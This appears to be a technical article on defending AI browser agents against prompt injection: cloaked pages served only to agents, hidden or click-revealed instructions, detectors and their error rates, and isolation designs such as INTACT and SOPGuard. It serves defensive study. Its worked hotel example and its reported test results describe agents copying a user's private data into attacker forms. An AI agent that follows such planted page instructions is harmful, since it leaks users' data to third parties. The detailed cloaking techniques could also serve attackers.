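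Zychlinski recommends PhishParrot as a model for finding pages cloaked against AI agents. PhishParrot itself would probably miss them, because it poses as people in different countries and Zychlinski's server shows people the harmless page. A version for agents would need to pose as AI agents and learn from examples of cloaked pages. PhishParrot started with data from 624 successful visits and 1,223 failed ones, and no comparable collection exists for agents.

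Some simple tools compare what agents and browsers receive. A checker called tirith, according to its source code on docs.rs, fetches one address under several user-agent strings and uses Chrome's copy as the baseline. If the Chrome request fails, it reports nothing, since every other copy would look different from an empty page. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how well online shops serve AI agents, mentions another open-source tool that fetches a shop's pages under several declared AI names and compares each with a browser's copy.

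Both tools could catch a server like SPLX's, which checked only the user-agent string. As far as is known, there are no published error rates for either tool on injected instructions. Zychlinski lists a large-scale search for agent cloaking as future work.

### What a scan can still miss

Ordinary pages differ between visitors for many reasons. A shop may recommend different products to different customers, or test two versions of a page on random visitors. If a passage goes to a share *q* of visitors, the chance that *n* independent visits all miss it is

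(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If a site rotates ten advertisements evenly, three ordinary visits have a 73% chance of missing the one in the agent's copy, and the scanner would then treat that advertisement as text that only the agent received. If an attacker shows an instruction to one agent in ten at random, the scanner would need 29 visits as an agent for a 95% chance of receiving it. CrawlPhish found random display on 1,623 phishing sites.

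More visits can also make a scanner less likely to see the attack. Two of the ten cloaking programs from 2016 showed the real content to each network address only once in 24 hours and sent repeat visitors the harmless page. A scanner that visits repeatedly from a single address to measure normal variation could trigger this rule, so it needs many addresses.

Network addresses are an even bigger problem for scanners when the target is an AI agent. A phishing site has to show its page to anyone who looks like a suitable victim, so a scanner may pass for one. A site that targets ChatGPT's fetcher can serve its hidden instructions only to requests from OpenAI's published addresses or, if the agent signs its requests, only to those with a valid signature. An outside scanner can't supply either. It could ask ChatGPT to open the page, but it would get the model's answer instead of the text the model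 received.

This method also can't check pages behind a login. A browser agent may read the user's messages and account pages, but an outside scanner can't fetch its own copies to compare.

No scanner can try every combination of clicks either. The 2016 system clicked the largest element on the page, then the others, until a click loaded a new address. This method could open a conspicuous pop-up but leave the hotel's "Pets and parking" panel closed. Two of the cloaking programs also required the visitor to take the next step within minutes, so a crawler that saved the link for later would miss the real content.

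The ordinary client can also be a poor baseline. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026), which compares agentic and ordinary crawlers on 2,000 websites, cites earlier findings that automation software such as Selenium changes what sites send and that inner pages differ from landing pages. If a site blocks the scanner's "ordinary" browser, the comparison has no normal copy. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) checks whether web studies report how often sites blocked them, which network they used, and whether the browser was headless. A scan for hidden instructions needs to report the same details, because otherwise "no differences" could mean that every client got the same harmless page.

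Rendering makes such a scan expensive. At the median times from the October 2026 fetching test, 1.6 seconds for a simple client and 19.7 for a browser, one simple client and three browsers visiting three times each would need about

3 × (1.6 + 3 × 19.7) ≈ 182 seconds

per page. For the 1.2 billion addresses in Khodayari's search, that adds up to nearly 7,000 years of computing time, before any clicks. Spread over 10,000 machines, the scan would take more than eight months, and many pages would have changed by then.

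False alarms would be just as hard to manage. Khodayari's search found planted text on one page in 124,000. At that rate, a scan with the 2016 system's 0.9% false-alarm rate would flag about 1,100 clean pages for every page with planted text. Most known planted text also isn't conditional. Multi-client comparison therefore makes more sense for pages already under suspicion, or for a short list of sites that agents visit often.

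Real visitors can also supply the copies. *Cloaker Catcher* (Duan, Wang and Lee, 2017) proposed a system based in the user's browser because existing methods couldn't detect cloaking based on network address. Invernizzi and colleagues had suggested a similar system, in which a search engine would attach to each link a short summary of the page its crawler received, and the user's browser would compare this with the page that arrived. An AI agent could send a summary of its own copy to a service that also collects summaries from ordinary browsers. The service wouldn't need to imitate an agent, because the agent makes the visit itself.

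The summary would have to be detailed, though. Invernizzi and colleagues warn that their scheme could miss a change as small as one new button, and a 20-word instruction would hardly affect a list of the page's main topics. But more detailed summaries could reveal private information from pages where the user is logged in. Fake visitors could also submit false summaries to get an honest site flagged. Invernizzi and colleagues would counter this by limiting the number of reports per visitor and going with the majority.

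## Defences inside the agent

An AI agent's own software receives every page that a site sends to the agent, including pages sent only to that agent, which an outside scanner may never receive. The software can filter the text, check it for instructions, and limit what the model can do after reading it.

Suppose a user asks a browser agent to find a free weekend in their calendar, book a particular hotel, and check its latest arrival time. The agent reads the calendar, opens the hotel's page and clicks "Show house rules". The server then sends the rules, which include the latest arrival time and an instruction for AI assistants to copy the title of the user's next calendar event into the booking form's "Special requests" box. The title is MAPLE, a harmless marker word. A real attacker would want something more valuable, such as a login code, but would face the same defences.

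### Choosing what the model reads

An agent that runs no scripts never receives text written by scripts, such as CEDAR or LANTERN. It can't open the house rules either, so it never receives the MAPLE instruction. But it does receive COMPASS, which a script deletes for ordinary visitors, and often BARREL, the text for browsers with scripts switched off. It is also exposed to cloaking. Zychlinski describes servers that detect when a visitor runs no scripts and send it a separate HTML-only page.

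With this defence, the agent also misses some page content. In the October 2026 fetching test, the simple client lost about one in nine of the pages that a browser could read. An agent that can't click is also unable to do interactive tasks such as booking a hotel.

A browser agent has to run scripts, but its software can pass the model only the text that is visible at that moment. A good filter would remove text that is set to `display: none`, tiny, off the page, the same colour as its background or covered by another element. It would block BIRCH, and would block FERN until the agent opened the panel. The agent would lose some useful text, such as labels for screen readers, and would need extra clicks to read closed panels. The filter would not block the MAPLE instruction, because the agent's click made it visible.

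Zychlinski recommends removing hidden elements, stripping out HTML tags and marking external text with delimiters, but didn't test any of these measures. The hidden elements need to be removed before the tags, because stripping the tags discards the styling that shows which text is hidden but keeps the text itself. Stripping the tags first could even make an agent more likely to follow hidden instructions, since the models in Khodayari's tests followed planted instructions more often in plain text than in HTML.

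Visibility filters cannot stop a cloaked page that puts its instruction in visible text, as Zychlinski's did. They check whether the agent's browser displays the text, but a cloaked site sends that browser a different page from the one people see.

An agent can also read the words in a screenshot and compare them with the DOM. Words that appear only in the DOM are probably hidden from view, and words that appear only in the screenshot may be part of an image or canvas. This could catch hiding tricks that a filter based on style rules misses. But reading a screenshot takes time, and a page that changes between the two captures will cause false alarms. The comparison also can't expose cloaking, because the DOM and the screenshot both come from the version of the page served to agents.

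| Text | Running no scripts | Passing on only visible text | Comparing the DOM with a screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRCH: hidden by styling | gets through | blocked | flagged |
| CEDAR: visible text that a script adds | blocked | gets through | gets through |
| COMPASS: deleted by a script | gets through | already gone | already gone |
| FERN: in a closed panel | gets through | blocked until the panel opens | flagged until the panel opens |
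| The MAPLE instruction: fetched on a click | blocked | gets through after the click | gets through after the click |
| ELDER: sent only to agents and shown openly | gets through | gets through | gets through |

### Checking every new observation

The MAPLE instruction arrives only after the agent's click, so the software has to check every new snapshot, not just the first. It should also check WebMCP tool descriptions. These checks can work for all three conditions because they don't depend on how the text got there.

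Checking every snapshot takes time. According to The Decoder, Perplexity's BrowseSafe detector takes less than half a second per check, while the leading reasoning models of 2025 took 2 to 20 seconds. For a task with 30 snapshots, that is under 15 seconds for BrowseSafe and one to ten minutes for the reasoning models. The check can run while the model chooses its next action, as long as the software holds that action until the result arrives.

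#### How well the detectors work

*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes the detector as one of several layers of defence. The system treats the agent's tool output as untrusted, prepares the raw web content and runs a classifier on it in parallel. It combines the results conservatively, presumably so that one suspicious passage is enough to flag a page. The model page for Perplexity's *BrowseSafe* gives an F1 score of 0.904 on the company's own test set.

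BrowseSafe did much worse in an outside test. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on imitations of five websites, with 100 attacked pages and 100 clean ones for each site.

| Detector | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe | 41–64% | 7–39% |
| WebSentinel | 0–1% | 6–44% |
| WARD | 0–2% | 26–47% |
| PromptArmor | 0–18% | 12–44% |
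| DataSentinel | 27–100% | 0–85% |

BrowseSafe's results correspond to F1 scores of 0.43 to 0.66. WebSentinel missed the fewest attacks, and some of its developers also co-wrote the study. The clean pages came from the real web while most of the attacked pages were synthetic, so the detectors may have reacted partly to that difference. Even so, a detector that misses about half the attacks on unfamiliar pages is weak protection on its own.

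Perplexity has since released a larger benchmark and a new detector. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections from pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They rewrote the surrounding text to protect privacy and paired each page with a copy without the injection. The benchmark has 38,675 pairs, of which 32,187 contain injections from live websites. The pages in each pair are otherwise the same, so a detector can't succeed by recognising the topic or layout.

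Their detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, has separate models for text and screenshots, each with only 0.8 billion parameters. The test set contains equal numbers of attacked and clean pages, so the published figures also give the share of attacks that each detector missed:

missed = 2 × (1 − accuracy) − false alarms.

| Detector | HTML: missed | HTML: false alarms | Accessibility tree: missed | Accessibility tree: false alarms |
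|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 2.1% | 1.4% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.5% | 14.3% | 3.9% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.4% | 21.0% | 3.2% | 19.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19.9% | 4.0% | 22.6% | 4.8% |

On screenshots, BrowseSafe-Guard missed 7.2% of attacks and wrongly flagged 6.1% of clean pages. It costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the frontier models.

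These results may overstate the new detector's performance. Perplexity's existing classifier and a list of suspicious phrases selected the candidate pages, and a panel of language models had to classify each one as containing an injection. Attacks that these systems miss are therefore probably rare in the benchmark. BrowseSafe-Guard was also trained on other pages from the same collection, and the first BrowseSafe detector also scored well on its own company's test.

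Even a low false-alarm rate can interrupt many tasks. If an agent takes 30 snapshots and each has an independent 5.8% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.058)³⁰ = 83%.

At the 1.4% rate for HTML, it is about 34%. Snapshots of the same page resemble each other, so the false alarms would probably affect fewer tasks but recur within them. A system could respond to an alarm by removing the suspicious passage, asking the user or abandoning the page. If it wrongly abandoned the hotel's page, the user would get no booking.

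Checking several forms of a page can catch more attacks. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, detected 73.7% of attacks using the best single form and 87.7% when a flag on any of the three text forms counted. However, this approach also combines the false alarms from all three. *BrowseSafe++* can't show whether comparing the DOM with a screenshot would reveal hidden text, because Chen and colleagues made sure each injection appeared in every form.

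A separate check before each action can help, even if the same model does both the checking and the task. When Chen and colleagues separately asked models about pages whose injections they had followed, the models recognised the page as an attack in 74% of cases. Such a check could have prevented many of these failures.

The attacks became much more effective when the attacker could adapt them. Chen and colleagues gave seven agents 1,024 tasks each. Another model revised each failed injection based on the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts.

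| Agent | Original injection succeeded | Succeeded within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% |
| The other five | 0.6–4.0% | 78.8–95.4% |

Most of the successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 only changed the agent's answer. Attacks on the answer succeeded 40.6% of the time, while attacks meant to make the agent change something else, such as a file or a message, succeeded 7.9% of the time. These agents ran without BrowseSafe-Guard, so the results show which attacks a detector has to stop but don't measure how well BrowseSafe-Guard stops them.

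#### Reading the page again before acting

Before a payment or another consequential action, the software can reread the page and compare it with the snapshot the model used to decide. If the price, the button or its destination has changed, the model has to decide again. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, an automatic check just before each action blocked the action every time the page had changed.

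The same reading can also catch the effects of an instruction the agent has already followed. Just before the agent clicks "Book", the "Special requests" box contains MAPLE, although the user made no special request. Software could detect this by comparing each completed field with the user's request. Checking only for changes since the last snapshot would miss it, because the agent typed the word earlier. The extra reading delays each important action, and pages that change constantly can cause unnecessary restarts unless the comparison is limited to the parts that matter.

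### Limits that work on a deceived model

*Building Browser Agents* argues that detection makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't eliminate any class of attack, and that even a small failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email or banking. The software can therefore also limit the agent's actions, in case the model tries to follow a hidden instruction.

#### Keeping page text away from the planner

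Zychlinski suggests splitting the agent into two models. A planner decides what to do and has access to the user's accounts, while an executor with few privileges reads the web pages. The executor passes structured data back to the planner instead of the page itself.

For the hotel, the planner might request the price as a number and the latest arrival time as a time. The MAPLE instruction can't fit in either field, so it never reaches the planner. But it could fit in a free-text field called "other rules". The executor could also still be tricked into reporting a false price. A planner that receives only fixed fields also can't respond to anything unexpected, such as a notice that the hotel's restaurant is closed. Zychlinski didn't test the design.

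*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) tested a stricter kind of separation called INTACT. The model first picks out the part of the page that matters for the task, then examines each element in that part in a separate call. Each call includes the user's request, the element and a log of earlier actions that omits text from other elements. The model decides whether to click, type in or select the element. Ordinary software carries out the decision only if the element allows it, so text in a paragraph can't cause a click on a button elsewhere.

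INTACT also records which script created or changed each element. When a chat supplier's script adds the word LANTERN to a shop's page, an ordinary browser treats the word as the shop's own. INTACT attributes it to the supplier and asks the user before acting on it. Iqbal found that, across 1,270 real pages, the ordinary browser's method wrongly attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself.

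To test INTACT, Iqbal inserted attacks into copies of 1,091 real pages and told the model to follow injected instructions. With a conventional planner that read the whole page, 73.1% of the attacks succeeded. With INTACT, 12.8% led the model to propose an unwanted step, and each step would have needed the user's approval. Nearly all of that 12.8% relied on the agent using the attacker's own element, such as a "Continue" button that looked like the next step of a form.

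The tests compared plans without carrying them out, so it is uncertain how much functionality INTACT loses. A language model judged that on 3.7% of ordinary tasks, only the conventional plan selected suitable elements. But its verdict was inconclusive for roughly a third of the plans from each planner, so the real loss may be larger. INTACT is clearly slower, taking a median of 83 seconds to plan a task, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional planner. Iqbal estimates that parallel calls could reduce INTACT's planning time to 12.5 seconds, but hasn't built that version.

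INTACT would probably keep MAPLE out of the form, because the call that reads the instruction can act only on a paragraph, and the call for the "Special requests" box receives neither the instruction nor the calendar. For the same reason, INTACT couldn't carry the free weekend from the calendar into the booking form, so the user would have to supply the dates. Iqbal assumes that the site is honest and that no attacker controls it, so INTACT is designed for script-written text from third parties and doesn't address a site that cloaks its pages.

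#### Restricting data between sites

In Brave's demonstration, Comet's assistant bypassed the same-origin policy by carrying data between sites. Wang and colleagues tried to restore the policy's protection. An *origin* is the combination of a page's scheme (such as https), host name and port number.

In the benchmark, an agent first does a task on a page with private information, such as an email account or a bank. It then visits a second site, where an injected instruction asks for that information. An attack succeeds only if the agent writes exactly the requested data into the second site. Attacks with handwritten instructions succeeded against BrowserOS, an open-source browser agent running GPT-5.4, in 3% to 100% of runs, depending on the pair of sites.

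Data can also cross between sites without an attacker. In another test, a page contained a frame from a different site, and the user asked the agent to write a summary of the whole page in one of the page's text boxes. The agent copied private data out of the frame every time. A detector can't prevent this, because there's no injected instruction to find.

The researchers added a safeguard called SOPGuard to BrowserOS. It works as follows:

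1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the text with the page's origin.
2. When the agent writes a summary or calculates something, the result inherits the labels of the text it came from.
3. When the agent is about to type text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin.
4. If any label differs, SOPGuard stops the agent and asks the user to approve or deny the action.

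SOPGuard asks the user whenever any origin attached to the text differs from the origin of the page that will receive it.

SOPGuard reduced the violation rate in the main tests to zero. The agent's performance on ordinary tasks did not change by a statistically detectable amount, and the tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer. Wang and colleagues count a transfer as authorised if the user approves it, so this result doesn't show that a hurried user would reject every harmful transfer.

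This limit applies to script-written, click-revealed and cloaked instructions alike, because it tracks the data instead of the instruction. It still depends partly on the model, because SOPGuard relies on the model to identify which earlier text a new result came from, and an attacker can try to mislead it at that step. In a test of 100 cases, such attacks raised the violation rate only slightly, but the researchers acknowledge that stronger ones may exist. SOPGuard also doesn't prevent harm within one site, such as an agent following an instruction to choose the hotel's most expensive room.

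#### Sandboxes and confirmation

A sandbox keeps files, passwords and accounts out of the agent's reach. Zychlinski's cloaked page contained a request for a secret key on the user's computer, which an agent without access to that key could not have supplied. If the hotel agent ran in a separate browser where the user wasn't logged in, it couldn't read MAPLE. It also couldn't find the free weekend, so the user would have to look it up.

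User confirmation depends on the user being able to tell a harmful action from a useful one. In the hotel booking, the user wants the agent to enter dates from the calendar, but SOPGuard would interrupt it. SOPGuard would interrupt again when the agent tried to enter MAPLE. Its pop-up would name the same two origins both times. Unless the pop-up also shows the text being transferred, the user has little reason to approve the first transfer and reject the second.

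Too many permission requests may also teach users to approve everything. INTACT requests permission only before steps on third-party elements, so it would have done so in 112 of Iqbal's 1,091 ordinary tasks, or about 10%. In 58 of those tasks, the request concerned a privacy consent dialog, and in another 22 it concerned a differently named domain that belonged to the site itself.

### What vendors say about their products

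Vendors combine several of these defences, but the descriptions below date mostly from late 2025 and may be out of date.

- **OpenAI.** According to Zhang and colleagues, the document OpenAI published with GPT-5 describes training models to ignore instructions in web pages and tool results. It also describes blocking live connections after tool calls to limit leaks. In a December 2025 post that Iqbal quotes, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".
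- **Anthropic.** Zhang and colleagues describe a combination of targeted training, detection and response for the Claude models of late 2025.
- **Google.** Chrome's agent hides frames from origins unrelated to the task, according to Iqbal. This can remove an advertisement's instructions if the advertisement is in its own frame. It doesn't remove text that a third-party script writes into the main page, such as LANTERN.
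- **Brave.** The measures it proposed in August 2025, after the Comet demonstration, were recommendations to browser makers and don't establish what Brave's own agent does now.
- **Perplexity.** The company told TechDefused's *Perplexity launches BrowseSafe benchmark for safer AI browsing* that it scans raw content before the agent uses it, limits tool permissions by default and asks users to confirm sensitive actions.

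These defences often didn't protect private data when Wang and colleagues tested two commercial browsers with handwritten instructions. ChatGPT Atlas, running GPT-5.5, copied the data to the second site in 99 of 150 runs, and Perplexity's Comet, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in 92 of 150. The researchers don't report which safeguards were active, so the results can't show whether a particular layer failed or was missing.
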